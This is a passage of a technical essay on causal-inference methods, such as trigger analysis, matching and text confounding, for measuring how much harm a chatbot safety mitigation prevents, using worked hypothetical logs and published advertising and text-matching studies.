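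The effects also differ in how much an evaluator must estimate. In the three-band log, Y(1) is observed for all 1,790 conversations where the mitigation fired, so estimating the ATT requires only estimating their Y(0) from the much larger group where it did not fire. Estimating the ATU requires estimating Y(1) for the other 98,210 conversations. In the low band, the evaluator has only 90 firings from which to estimate Y(1) for 89,910 conversations. The ATE requires both sets of estimates.

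### The effect of having the mitigation armed

The deployment effect measures how much harm the mitigation prevents across all traffic. It is the change in the average outcome from having the mitigation armed instead of switched off. None of the four effects measures this directly, but it follows from the ATT in a few steps.

When the mitigation is off, every conversation has outcome Y(0). When it is armed, a conversation has outcome Y(1) if the mitigation fires and, by assumption, still has outcome Y(0) if it doesn't. Arming therefore changes the outcome by Y(1) − Y(0) in the share p of conversations where the mitigation fires, and by zero in the rest. Averaging over all conversations gives

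deployment effect = p × ATT + (1 − p) × 0 = p × ATT.

In the three-band log, this product is 0.0179 × −15.92, or −0.285 points. A direct count gives the same answer. Per 100,000 conversations, the bands produce 400, 720 and 90 harmful replies with the mitigation off, or 1,210 in total, and 925 with it armed. The mitigation therefore prevents 285 harmful replies, 240 in the high band and 45 in the medium band.

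The benefit of the deployed mitigation and the ATE of firing are both averages over all 100,000 conversations, but the ATE compares firing in every conversation with firing in none. Firing in every conversation would prevent 750 harmful replies. An evaluator who reported the ATE as the benefit of the deployed mitigation would overstate that benefit by a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the ATE by the firing rate would give 13 harmful replies prevented, which understates the benefit by a factor of about 21.

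The deployment effect has counterparts in other fields. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from a network of governance and politics researchers, describes the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of giving someone the opportunity to receive a treatment. In its example, a health agency posts cards encouraging people to take aspirin for headaches, but some ignore the card. Arming a mitigation is like posting the cards, and firing is like taking the aspirin. The intent-to-treat effect equals the ATE only if everyone complies, which here would mean that the mitigation fires on every conversation.

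EGAP also defines an attributable effect, which is the number of outcomes among the treated that would not have happened without the treatment. It is a count instead of an average, and for this mitigation it is −285. Public health researchers use a similar quantity, the causal attributable risk. *Bridging binarization* (2026), a paper on continuous treatments, generalizes this risk by comparing the expected outcome under a policy with the expected outcome in the world as observed. If the policy is to switch the mitigation off, the expected outcome is 1.210%, compared with 0.925% in the world as observed, and the difference is again 0.285 points.

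The identity depends on the assumption that arming changes nothing in conversations where the mitigation doesn't fire. Because there are so many of those conversations, even a small violation matters a great deal. Suppose users' efforts to get past the classifier raise the harm rate in the 98,210 other conversations from 0.83% to 1.12%. That rise of 0.29 percentage points would cancel the mitigation's entire benefit, while the comparison within the 1,790 conversations could still show a large reduction. The error can also go the other way if the mitigation discourages some people from attempting misuse at all.

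The deployment effect is less sensitive than the ATT to what counts as firing. In the low band, the mitigation fires 90 times with no effect. If an evaluator left those firings out, the ATT would rise in size from −15.9 to −16.8 points and the firing rate would fall from 1.79% to 1.70%, but their product, the deployment effect, would still be −0.285 points. Judged by the ATT alone, a mitigation can therefore look better or worse depending on how many ineffective firings the evaluator includes.

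### Trigger analysis in online experiments

Technology companies have long used the same identity to test features that few people encounter. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, report that some features at Microsoft triggered on less than 0.1% of traffic. A search engine might improve its answers about the weather, which affects only people who search for the weather. To test the change, the company runs an A/B test, randomly assigning users to the old version or the new one. If it compares all the users in the two groups, noise from people who never searched for the weather can hide the effect.

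Trigger analysis compares only the cases that the feature could have affected. The analyst then scales the result down to the whole population, a step called dilution. For an outcome that adds up across cases, such as the number of searches per user, the formula is

overall effect = effect on triggered cases × share of cases triggered,

which is p × ATT in different words. Deng and Hu derive it in the same way, by splitting the population into triggered and untriggered cases and setting the effect on the second group to zero.

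This comparison is between triggered cases in the treatment group and cases in the control group that would have triggered, unlike the misleading comparison at the start of this section. To find those control cases, the company needs to run the trigger for the control group and record when it would have shown the feature, which Deng and Hu call counterfactual logging. For a safety mitigation, shadow mode does this. In the three-band log, such an experiment would compare a 5.98% harm rate where the mitigation fired with a 21.90% rate where it would have fired, and the difference is the ATT.

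*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) puts the reduction in variance at about 20-fold when 5% of cases trigger. Deng and Hu report a consistent result from an experiment where 5.26% of users triggered the feature and a refined version of the method cut the variance to 4.4% of its original value.

For rare harms, discarding conversations that don't trigger the mitigation can reduce variance less than the usual rule of thumb predicts. In an experiment with 100,000 conversations like these in each group, it would cut the variance only about fivefold, though the firing rate of 1.79% might suggest 56-fold. The rule assumes that outcomes vary about equally in triggered and untriggered conversations. Here harm is concentrated in the triggered ones, so discarding the others removes less noise.

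An experiment can also test the assumption that the feature has no effect on untriggered cases. Deng and Hu recommend comparing the untriggered cases in the two groups, which should look alike if the assumption holds. In their three experiments the differences were not significant (p = 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55). They accept the assumption when the test finds no significant difference, but this is risky for a mitigation. With 100,000 conversations in each group, the test would almost certainly detect the 0.29-point rise that would cancel the benefit, but it could easily miss a rise of 0.05 points, which would cancel about a sixth of it. The test can't be run on a log in which the mitigation was always armed.

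Deng and Hu distinguish two versions of the analysis according to how long an effect might last. Session-trigger analysis keeps only the sessions in which the feature triggered. User-trigger analysis also keeps a user's later sessions, in case the first encounter changed how the person behaved. The second version is safer when users can learn from a mitigation which requests get blocked, but it is somewhat less precise because it includes many sessions in which the feature did not trigger.

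The simple formula can fail when the outcome is a rate for each user. In an example from Deng and Hu, one user has two sessions and a feature saves 100 milliseconds in one of them, an average of 50 per session. Another user has ten sessions and the feature saves 20 milliseconds in one, an average of 2. The average saving across the two users is 26 milliseconds, but multiplying the average triggered saving, 60, by the average share of sessions triggered, 30%, gives 18. The formula fails here because the user with the larger saving also triggers the feature in a larger share of sessions. The same could happen with a mitigation if the outcome were each user's share of harmful replies, since the effect may be largest for the users who trigger it most. Counting every conversation equally, as in the three-band log, avoids the problem.

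The term "average treatment effect" (ATE) can refer to different quantities in these literatures. Deng and Hu use it for the overall effect, which fits their definition of treatment as assignment to the version of the service with the new feature. That corresponds to arming. An evaluator who defines treatment as firing would use ATE for the effect of firing instead. In the three-band log, the effect of arming is −0.285 points and the effect of firing is −0.75 points.

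The meaning of "triggered" also varies. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2025) uses the word for cases where the two versions produce different outputs. By that definition, a request does not count as triggered if the classifier fires on it but the model would have refused it in the same words.

### When the ATE and the ATT coincide

Tian and colleagues give an exact expression, already known in the field, for the difference between the two effects:

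ATT − ATE = cov(τ(x), e(x)) / p.

The covariance, cov, measures how the effect and the chance of firing vary together. In the three-band log it is −0.285 − (0.0179 × −0.75), or −0.272 points. It is negative because the largest reductions in harm are in the band where the mitigation fires most. Dividing it by p, which is 0.0179, gives −15.2, the difference between the ATT of −15.9 and the ATE of −0.75. The gap is so wide for rarely triggered mitigations because the covariance is divided by a small p. In a simulated example from Heiss about mosquito nets and malaria risk, 52% of people use a net, and the ATT of −16.3 is close to the ATE of −15.0.

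The ATE and the ATT are equal when the covariance is zero, for example when the effect is the same in every conversation. A constant effect is practically impossible for a mitigation against rare harms, because the mitigation can't lower the rate of harm by 5 percentage points in a band where the rate is 0.1%. Even a mitigation that removed three quarters of the harm in every band would have an ATT of −16.4 points and an ATE of −0.91 points.

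The ATT and the ATE can also be equal by coincidence. Suppose the fallback model gave more harmful detail than the original in the high band and raised the rate of harm there by 4.72 points, while the effects in the other bands stayed the same. Both estimates would be −0.40 points. An evaluator who inferred from this that the effect was uniform would miss the increase in harm in the high band.

The remaining way for the ATT to equal the ATE is for the mitigation to fire at the same rate in every band. If a developer replaced the classifier with a rule that fired on a random 1.79% of conversations, both effects would be −0.75 points. The mitigation would then prevent about 13 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations, instead of the 285 it prevents with the classifier.

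## How matching estimates the effect

Matching estimates the outcomes missing from a log using the outcomes of similar conversations. A conversation is triggered if the mitigation fired in it. For each triggered conversation, the evaluator finds an untriggered one that looked much the same beforehand and uses its outcome to estimate the triggered conversation's Y(0). The average difference in outcome between the triggered conversations and their matches estimates the ATT.

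A matched study has seven steps: choose the estimand, choose the features, define a distance, match, check balance, compare outcomes and state the uncertainty. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, treats the first five steps as the design of the study and advises researchers to finish it without using the outcomes. Evaluators can redo the matching until the balance is good, but if they can see the harm rates while doing so, they might stop, even unintentionally, at the version that makes the mitigation look best.

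### From features to pairs

Once the estimand is settled, the evaluator chooses which features to match on. Stuart recommends including too many rather than too few. A feature unrelated to the outcome makes the estimate slightly noisier, whereas leaving out a confounder can bias it badly. The features must still come from before the trigger fired. To give both groups the same starting point, the evaluator can use balanced risk set matching, which Stuart mentions. Here, it would pair each triggered conversation with one that got equally far without the trigger firing.

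The distance measures how different two conversations are. Exact matching is the strictest choice. It pairs conversations only if they have the same value for every feature, so it quickly runs out of possible pairs. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categorical features. The Mahalanobis distance is less strict. It combines the differences on all features, adjusting for how much each feature varies and how the features are correlated, and it works well with fewer than about eight features.

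When matching uses many features, a larger log may reduce the bias from imperfect matches only slowly. Xu, Zhang and Yang (2023), in *Augmented match weighted estimators for average treatment effects*, cite a result that implies this bias can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of conversations and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the bias could take about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many conversations.

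Matching on the propensity score avoids this problem by reducing the features to one number, but it requires a good model of when the mitigation fires. Stuart reports that matching on the log-odds of the score, ln[e/(1 − e)], can be particularly effective. Log-odds suit a mitigation that rarely fires because they better reflect large relative differences between small scores. Scores of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by 0.009, the same as scores of 0.500 and 0.509, even though the first pair represents a tenfold difference in the chance of firing. In log-odds, the first pair is 2.3 apart and the second is 0.04 apart.

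The most common way to form the pairs is nearest-neighbour matching, which takes the triggered conversations one at a time and pairs each with the closest untriggered one. The order can affect the pairs when several triggered conversations have the same closest partner. Optimal matching avoids this by minimizing the total distance over all pairs. An evaluator can also give each triggered conversation several partners, which reduces noise but adds worse matches. For a mitigation, though, the most important choice may be whether to reuse untriggered conversations as partners.

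### With and without replacement

In the three-band log, exact matching on the risk band removes all the confounding, because we assumed that chance alone decides which conversations trigger the mitigation within a band. Matching with replacement puts each partner back in the pool after use. The 800 triggered conversations in the high band then share 200 untriggered ones, and each of those serves four times on average. The partners' average harm rate is

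(800 × 40% + 900 × 8% + 90 × 0.1%) / 1,790 = 21.90%.

The triggered conversations' own rate is 5.98%. The difference is −15.9 points, which is the true ATT.

Xu and colleagues point out that the number of times each partner serves plays the same role as the odds of firing, which are 0.8/0.2, or 4, in the high band. Another method, weighting by the odds, skips the pairing and gives each untriggered conversation a weight of e(x)/(1 − e(x)).

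Matching without replacement uses each partner only once, so the high band runs out after 200 pairs and 600 high-risk conversations have no partner. If the evaluator drops them, the estimate is

(200 × −30 + 900 × −5 + 90 × 0) / 1,190 = −8.8 points.

This is a correct average for the 1,190 matched conversations, but it is little more than half the ATT. Keeping the 600 unmatched conversations and accepting inexact matches would be worse. Their nearest available partners are in the medium band, so the evaluator would compare their 10% harm rate with the partners' 8%. The mitigation would seem to increase harm in conversations where it reduced harm by 30 points, and the overall estimate would be −5.2 points.

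An evaluator could easily miss this shortage. Stuart suggests matching without replacement when untreated cases outnumber treated ones by more than about three to one. The log as a whole meets that condition, with 55 untriggered conversations for every triggered one, but the high band has only one untriggered conversation for every four triggered ones.

Reusing partners makes the estimate less precise. If each triggered conversation has one partner and each of the 200 high-band partners serves four times, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the 95% confidence interval is −19.3 to −12.6. More than four fifths of the variance comes from those 200 conversations. An evaluator who treated all 1,790 pairs as independent would report a standard error of 1.1 points. Dropping the 600 unmatched conversations also gives a narrower interval, but that interval, −10.9 to −6.7, excludes the true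 ATT.

The usual software shortcut for computing such intervals is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Xu and colleagues warn that the bootstrap fails for matching with a fixed number of partners, because resampling doesn't reproduce how often each conversation is used as a partner. Stuart writes that researchers disagree about whether to account for uncertainty in the propensity score, though under fairly general conditions ignoring it makes the intervals too wide.

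### Matching in both directions

Finding a partner for each triggered conversation can't give the ATE, because it never estimates what would have happened if the mitigation had fired in the other conversations. In simplified form, the estimators that Xu and colleagues describe are:

ATT estimate = average over triggered conversations of [Y − Ŷ(0)]

ATE estimate = average over all conversations of [Ŷ(1) − Ŷ(0)]

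Here Ŷ is the conversation's own outcome if the log contains it, and otherwise the average outcome of its partners. Estimating the ATE therefore also requires a triggered partner for every untriggered conversation.

In the three-band log, matching would have to pair 89,910 untriggered low-band conversations with the 90 triggered ones, using each triggered conversation about 999 times. Those 90 usually contain no harmful reply, and the ATE estimate is then about −0.84 points, apart from chance variation in the other bands. But there is a 9% chance that they contain at least one. A single harmful reply would count about 1,000 times and move the estimate to +0.16, making the mitigation appear harmful on average. The same reply would change the ATT estimate by only 0.06 points.

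Full matching can estimate either effect. It sorts all the conversations into sets, each with at least one triggered and one untriggered conversation. The evaluator finds the difference in outcomes within each set and then averages across sets. Weighting the sets by their number of triggered conversations gives the ATT, while weighting them by their total size gives the ATE. In a study of coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test, full matching reduced the gap in propensity scores from 1.1 standard deviations to between 0.01 and 0.02. Subclassification is similar but sorts conversations by propensity score into a few broad groups, often five to ten. With both methods, the effect estimated depends on the weights, so a reader can't identify it from the method's name alone.

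### The assumptions behind the ATT and the ATE

*Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* (Das, Salam and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions for estimating the ATE. The first is that the treatment has a single version and that one subject's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. The single-version part is hard to defend for a mitigation that sometimes refuses and sometimes hands the request to another model. The second is unconfoundedness, which means that among conversations with the same recorded features, whether the mitigation fires is unrelated to both Y(0) and Y(1). The third is overlap, which means that e(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of conversation.

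The ATT needs less. It can be written as

ATT = E[Y(1) | fired] − E[Y(0) | fired].

The log contains the first term. To estimate the second, matching takes triggered conversations with features x and substitutes the average outcome of untriggered conversations with the same features. The substitution is valid if

E[Y(0) | fired, x] = E[Y(0) | not fired, x].

This condition doesn't involve Y(1), so only Y(0) has to be unconfounded. Partners need to exist only where the mitigation fires, so e(x) must be below 1 there but can be zero elsewhere. If a mitigation never fires on questions about recipes, an evaluator can still estimate its ATT but not its ATE, because the log has no triggered recipe conversations.

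Matching can also get the ATT right and the ATE wrong when overlap holds. Suppose a trigger is more sensitive to English than to other languages, and the log doesn't record language. The original model is equally likely to give harmful detail in any language, but the fallback model refuses more reliably in English. Firing is then unrelated to Y(0), so matching gives the right ATT. The ATE is wrong because matching assumes the fallback would have worked as well in the untriggered conversations, many of which aren't in English.

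The ATT's weaker assumption still concerns Y(0), the outcome that a user's intent affects most. If the recorded features don't capture intent, the estimates of Y(0) are too low, so the ATT estimate is also wrong.

### Checking balance

After matching, the evaluator checks whether the triggered conversations and their partners have similar features. The usual statistic is the standardized mean difference:

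SMD = (mean among triggered − mean among partners) / standard deviation among triggered.

Stuart's rule of thumb is that the standardized difference in means between the two groups should be below 0.25 in absolute value, and the ratio of their variances between 0.5 and 2. The rule describes when a regression can be trusted to remove the remaining differences, so it doesn't guarantee that those differences are harmless.

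In the three-band log, 44.7% of triggered conversations are in the high band, compared with 0.2% of untriggered ones, an SMD of 0.89. If the 600 leftover conversations were matched to medium-band ones, the SMD would still be 0.67, so the evaluator shouldn't use the resulting estimate of −5.2. If the evaluator dropped the 600 instead, the matched groups would be perfectly balanced, with an SMD of zero, and the estimate would be −8.8. A good SMD therefore doesn't show that a study has estimated the ATT.

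Two groups can also have the same feature averages but differ in how the features combine. Suppose half the triggered conversations mention a pathogen and half ask for a laboratory protocol, and the same is true of their partners. Both SMDs are zero. But if the two features always occur together in the triggered group and are independent among the partners, half of the triggered conversations have both features and only a quarter of the partners do. Stuart recommends checking squares and pairs of features for this reason.

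The 0.25 threshold is also loose for rare features that strongly affect harm. Suppose 3% of triggered conversations come from users with a record of misuse, compared with 0.5% of their matched partners. The SMD is about 0.15, which passes. If 90% of those users' conversations would end in a harmful reply without the mitigation, compared with 10% for everyone else, the imbalance biases the estimate upward by 2 points, enough to hide a true ATT of −2 points.

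Some studies instead test whether the differences are statistically significant. Stuart advises against this, because discarding conversations at random makes any difference less significant without making the groups more alike.

### Facebook advertising

No published study appears to have matched triggered and untriggered conversations to measure the effect of a chatbot's safety mitigation. The closest evidence on how well matching might work comes from Facebook, where researchers have applied it to logged data and compared the results with those of randomized experiments.

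When an advertiser runs an experiment on Facebook, Facebook randomly assigns the target audience to a test group or a control group. People in the test group see the ad if they visit the site and the ad wins the auction for a space on their page. People in the control group see the auction's runner-up instead. Being in the test group is like having a mitigation armed, and seeing the ad is like having it fire. Because the deployment effect equals p × ATT, dividing the difference between the groups by the share of the test group that saw the ad gives the ATT. To imitate somebody who has only a log, the researchers then set the control group aside and compare people in the test group who saw the ad with similar people in that group who didn't.

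Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, did this for 15 US campaigns from 2015, with between 2 million and 140 million users each. They tried several kinds of matching and regression. In half of the campaigns, every method was off by a factor of three in its estimate of how much the ad increased purchases. Most of the errors were overestimates. People who spend more time online are more likely both to see an ad and to buy something online, and Facebook's delivery system favours people it expects to buy. The researchers calculated that, for some campaigns, removing the error would require an extra variable that explained more than all the variables they already had.

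Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether better data and more flexible models would fix this, using 663 experiments, 1,673 outcomes, 7.9 billion user observations and more than 5,000 features. They used deep learning to estimate propensity scores, sorted users into 100 strata and weighted each stratum by the number of people who saw the ad, which targets the ATT. They also tried double machine learning, a newer method that models the outcome as well as the exposure. The table gives the median lift, which is the ATT as a percentage of Y(0).

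| Outcome | Experiment | Matching by strata | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

The matching estimate differed significantly from the experimental result for 1,482 of the 1,673 outcomes (89%). It was closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison was for at least about 80% of outcomes of each type, but it removed more than half of the raw comparison's error for only about 40% of outcomes.

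Gordon and colleagues describe this as "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'" Whether someone sees an ad depends on the state of each auction at that moment, including predictions that the system keeps updating. Platforms typically don't store those data. Gordon and colleagues had many features, but most described the user before the campaign began.

### Links shared by friends

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) reports a more encouraging result from the same platform. Eckles and Bakshy asked how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing that a friend has shared it. In the experiment, Facebook hid friends' posts of particular links from a small random share of users, which gave 220 million observations, each pairing a user with a link. For the matched comparison, the researchers replaced the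 experimental control group with 677 million observations of users who, for ordinary reasons, hadn't seen a friend share the link.

In the experiment, people shared 0.130% of the links they had seen a friend share and 0.019% of those that Facebook had hidden, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The raw comparison gave a ratio of 28.5. Adjusted for age and gender, the estimate was still more than three times too high. Adding one more variable, how often the person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, reduced the ratio to 8.9. With all 3,719 variables, it was 7.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

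These errors look much larger when the effect is expressed as a ratio than as a difference. The raw estimate was 320% too high as a ratio, but only 13% too high as a difference in percentage points (0.126 instead of 0.111), which is how this study would report an ATT. The difference could not have exceeded 0.130, the sharing rate among people who saw the friend's post.

### Why the verdicts differ

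Part of the explanation is that a friend's post has such a large effect. The experiment and the matched comparison use the same observed Y(1), so all the error comes from estimating Y(0). Eckles and Bakshy's full model estimated Y(0) at 91% of its true value. That error matters little when the true ratio of Y(1) to Y(0) is 6.8. But if an ad increased purchases by 5%, the same error would produce an estimated increase of 15%, three times the true effect.

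Matching also estimated Y(0) less accurately in the advertising study, so effect size isn't the only explanation. The median lifts imply an estimated Y(0) of about 64% of the true value for late outcomes and 47% for early ones. These figures are rough because the medians may come from different campaigns.

The next table applies the same shortfalls to the three-band log, where the true Y(0) among triggered conversations is 21.90% and the observed harm rate is 5.98%.

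| Estimated Y(0) as a share of the true value | Where a shortfall like this occurred | Estimated ATT in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | −15.9 |
| 91% | Shared links, all variables | −14.0 |
| 64% | Advertising, late outcomes | −8.0 |
| 47% | Advertising, early outcomes | −4.4 |
| 24% | Shared links, no adjustment | +0.8 |

Underestimating Y(0) exaggerates the benefit of an ad but understates the benefit of a mitigation, because Y is then a measure of harm. In the last row, the error makes an effective mitigation look slightly harmful. A mitigation that prevents most of the harm in triggered conversations can still look effective despite a moderate error, but one that prevents a tenth of it probably won't.

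The studies also differ in how well their variables captured the reason for exposure. People tend to have friends who read the same websites, so a person's past sharing from a website is close to a direct measure of the main confounder. Adjusting for it worked only where there was enough history. For the fifth of websites that had been least popular beforehand, Eckles and Bakshy found all the adjusted estimates about as biased as the raw one. The advertising researchers had up to a month of each user's past purchases and similar actions, but no data from the auctions that determined who saw the ad.

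Most mitigations leave a far larger pool of possible partners than the ad experiments did, though few of the untriggered conversations may be high-risk. In the median ad experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad, which left few people to serve as partners, and Gordon and colleagues found larger errors where exposure was higher. The closest equivalent of past sharing would be a user's record of similar requests before the trigger fired. New accounts have no such record, and neither do users trying a kind of misuse for the first time.

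## Why matching on prompt features fails to balance confounders

The Facebook researchers lacked the auction data that determined who saw an ad. An evaluator of a safety mitigation may have all the data that determined whether the mitigation fired, because the log stores the conversation that the classifier read. Matching on all of this data removes the confounding, but no untriggered conversation can match a triggered one, because the classifier would have flagged any conversation with exactly the same content. Matching on less of it produces matches, but the matched untriggered conversations differ from the triggered ones in the danger that the classifier detected.

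### Two questions about one bacterium

Suppose one user asks "What does this bacterium need to grow for my school project?" and another asks "What does this bacterium need to grow without anyone finding out?" The mitigation fires only on the second question. Both questions have the same topic, language and length, so an evaluator who matches on those features would pair them and use the reply to the first user to estimate what the second would have received without the mitigation.

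Suppose the log has 1,000 conversations about growing this bacterium. In 100 of them the user wants dangerous help, and the mitigation fires on 95 of those. It also fires on 9 of the 900 ordinary conversations. Without the mitigation, 40% of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the ordinary ones would end in a harmful reply. Firing lowers the rate to 10% in the dangerous conversations and leaves it at 1% in the ordinary ones. The true ATT is (95 × −30 + 9 × 0) / 104, or −27.4 percentage points.

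| Features used for matching | Chance of firing, given those features | Estimated ATT in points |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 10.4% | +8.0 |
| Topic and danger | 95% if dangerous, 1% if ordinary | −27.4 on average |
| Everything the classifier read | 100% or 0% | No estimate possible |

Matching on topic alone passes the usual checks. All 1,000 conversations have the same topic, so topic is perfectly balanced, and the mitigation has only a 10.4% chance of firing, so there are plenty of untreated conversations to match with. But nearly all of these are ordinary conversations, so the estimate of Y(0) is 1.2% when the true figure is 36.6%. This makes the mitigation appear to increase harm, although it prevents three quarters of it.

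Matching on danger as well gives the right answer on average, but the estimate then depends on the five dangerous conversations that the classifier missed. Each one serves as the match for 19 triggered conversations, so one more harmful reply among the five would move the estimate by 18 points. The log also doesn't record danger, so the evaluator has to measure it from the text. The more closely that measure tracks the features the classifier used, the fewer untriggered conversations there are to match with triggered ones.

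### When the features determine the trigger

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that data like that in the table's last row cannot reveal the effect without further assumptions. The paper studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict, such as a bank's estimate of a borrower's risk, which sets the interest rate and so affects whether the borrower can repay. If the estimate is a fixed function of the recorded features, borrowers with the same features always get the same estimate. A model in which the estimate affects repayment can then fit the data just as well as one in which only the borrower's features do.

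A log with a deterministic trigger has the same ambiguity. Suppose 10% of flagged conversations of a certain kind end in a harmful reply. The mitigation may have cut the rate from 40%, or the model might have refused most of those requests without it. Every flagged conversation in the log fits both explanations, so a larger log would not help distinguish them.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect can be recovered. In the first, the system makes some decisions at random. In the second, its output jumps at a threshold, so cases on either side can be compared. In the third, the system's output varies with some feature of the prompt in a more complex way than harm otherwise would. For example, if harm would rise in a straight line with that feature while the output rises in a curve, any curve in the observed outcomes must come from the system's action,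 and the size of that curve gives the effect.

That argument is hard to use for a mitigation. The evaluator would have to know the shape of the relationship between prompts and harm without the mitigation, which the log does not show for flagged prompts. If that relationship is curved, the method attributes the curvature to the mitigation. The proof also assumes that the effect is proportional to the system's output. For a trigger that either fires or doesn't, this means the effect must be the same for every prompt, which is practically impossible for a mitigation against rare harms.

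### What balanced features leave out

An evaluator who can't match on the full text has to summarize it, and the summary can leave out what the classifier responded to. *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) gives an example from censorship on Chinese social media. A summary by topic treats two posts as the same if they devote equal attention to large public marches, but censors are more likely to remove a post about a political protest than one about a holiday parade.

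Matching on the estimated propensity score alone produces a different kind of odd pair. Roberts and colleagues note that it could match a post about a protest with a pornographic one, because censors are equally likely to remove either. Such a match can be valid in theory, but someone reading the pair can't tell whether the method has worked. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend matching on topic and propensity together and then reading the pairs.

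An embedding is a richer summary, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. But distance between embeddings measures general similarity, and one alarming sentence in a long conversation may barely affect it. *Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (Weld, West and colleagues, 2020) tested a comparable situation by adding one or a few invented posts, about events such as a serious illness, to real Reddit histories averaging 41 posts per user. The added posts marked the users most likely to receive a treatment. Methods that first summarized each history by topic performed worst on nearly all the tests, and sometimes did no better than making no adjustment. The paper suggests that a summary built without regard to treatment tends to miss a signal that takes up only a small part of the text.

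Earlier turns create a similar problem. "And what comes after that?" is harmless in a conversation about baking and worrying in one about toxins, but an evaluator who matches on the latest message alone would pair the two conversations. Including earlier messages in the summary helps only if it keeps their order. A user who asks for dangerous instructions, gets a refusal and then asks for the same thing as fiction has behaved differently from one who was writing fiction all along. Weld and colleagues found in an additional test that none of the methods they evaluated could represent the order of a user's posts.

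Account history may not appear in the conversation text. If a mitigation's trigger uses account trust signals, a user with a record of misuse may be more likely both to trigger the mitigation and to keep pushing for a harmful reply. Checking that the groups are balanced on every word of the conversation would not reveal this difference.

Whether a user's intent confounds the comparison depends on what the evaluator matches on. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) distinguishes between text that serves as a surrogate for a hidden confounder and text whose language is itself the confounder. A trigger involves both, since the classifier responds to the language and the later course of the conversation depends on the user's intent. Suppose a novelist and a would-be poisoner send identical conversations. A trigger that reads only the text treats them alike, so intent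 does not confound a comparison among identical texts. Intent becomes a confounder when the evaluator matches on a summary instead, because among conversations with the same summary, would-be poisoners more often write the versions that the classifier flags.

### Discarding the part of the text that predicts treatment

Studies of the effects of writing style face the same conflict between overlap and confounding. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) addresses questions such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The analyst needs to adjust for the rest of the email, including its subject, but the full text also shows whether the email is polite, so the probability of treatment given the full text is always 0 or 1.

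They keep only the information that helps predict the outcome. They train a small language model to predict each text's outcome twice, once as if the text were treated and once as if it were not. These two numbers replace the text. The analyst estimates the propensity score from them and combines it with the outcome predictions using double machine learning. The two numbers leave out wording that reveals the treatment but is otherwise irrelevant to the outcome, which can restore overlap. The resulting effect is an average over the treated texts, the same population as an ATT.

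Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes and a true effect of either 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the average absolute bias was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a simpler method that used only the outcome predictions. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of repetitions, but the simpler method's intervals almost never did. They also applied the method to real consumer complaints. In a raw comparison, polite complaints were 3.8 points less likely to get a timely response, but after adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was an increase of 20 points.

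Part of this approach carries over to mitigations. An evaluator can safely ignore anything that affects whether the classifier fires but is otherwise unrelated to harm. If a classifier flags too many conversations with Latin species names, and the names are unrelated to danger, a flagged conversation with a Latin name can be matched with an unflagged one that has none. Roberts and colleagues add that matching on such features can amplify the bias from confounders the analyst didn't record.

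Developers train classifiers to detect danger, so most of the information that predicts firing also predicts harm. In the bacterium example, a perfect prediction of Y(0) would be 40% for a dangerous conversation and 1% for an ordinary one. Replacing the text with that number gives the middle row of the table again, with firing chances of 95% and 1%. The model would also have to estimate the 40% from untriggered conversations, of which only five are dangerous. Gui and Veitch's method therefore depends on the classifier's misses as much as matching does.

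Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) remove the treatment information more directly in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They generate texts with more or less of a chosen feature by adjusting language models' internal representations of it. They then measure how strongly the feature appears in each text and call the top fifth treated and the bottom fifth untreated. The adjustment may also change other aspects of the text, so the analyst needs to control for them, but embeddings of the texts predict the treatment almost perfectly.

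The proposed remedy, residualization, predicts each number in the embedding from the treatment and subtracts the prediction. Feldman and colleagues prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ limits how much the rest of the text still differs between treated and untreated cases after the adjustment, and L is the most the expected outcome can change per unit of difference in the text. Residualization substantially reduced the bias in simulations. But the researchers generated the simulated outcomes from the residualized embeddings, so the information that residualization discards could not have been a confounder.

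Suppose one number in the embedding measures danger, which would be the main confounder in a deployment log, and that it averages 0.9 among triggered conversations and 0.1 among the others. Residualization subtracts each group's average, so a typical triggered conversation and a typical untriggered one both end up at zero. The evaluator would match them, and a balance check on the residualized numbers would show no difference. The theorem's bound on the bias would not help much either. If moving from 0 to 1 on this scale raises the harm rate by 40 points, L is 40 and δ is at least 0.8, so the bound is at least 64 points.

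When the treatment is the politeness of a text, an embedding that reveals politeness encodes the treatment itself, and an analyst can remove that information. A system's response to danger is a different kind of treatment because the text that predicts it was written before the response and may have affected the outcome independently of the response.

### Overlap lost through too many words

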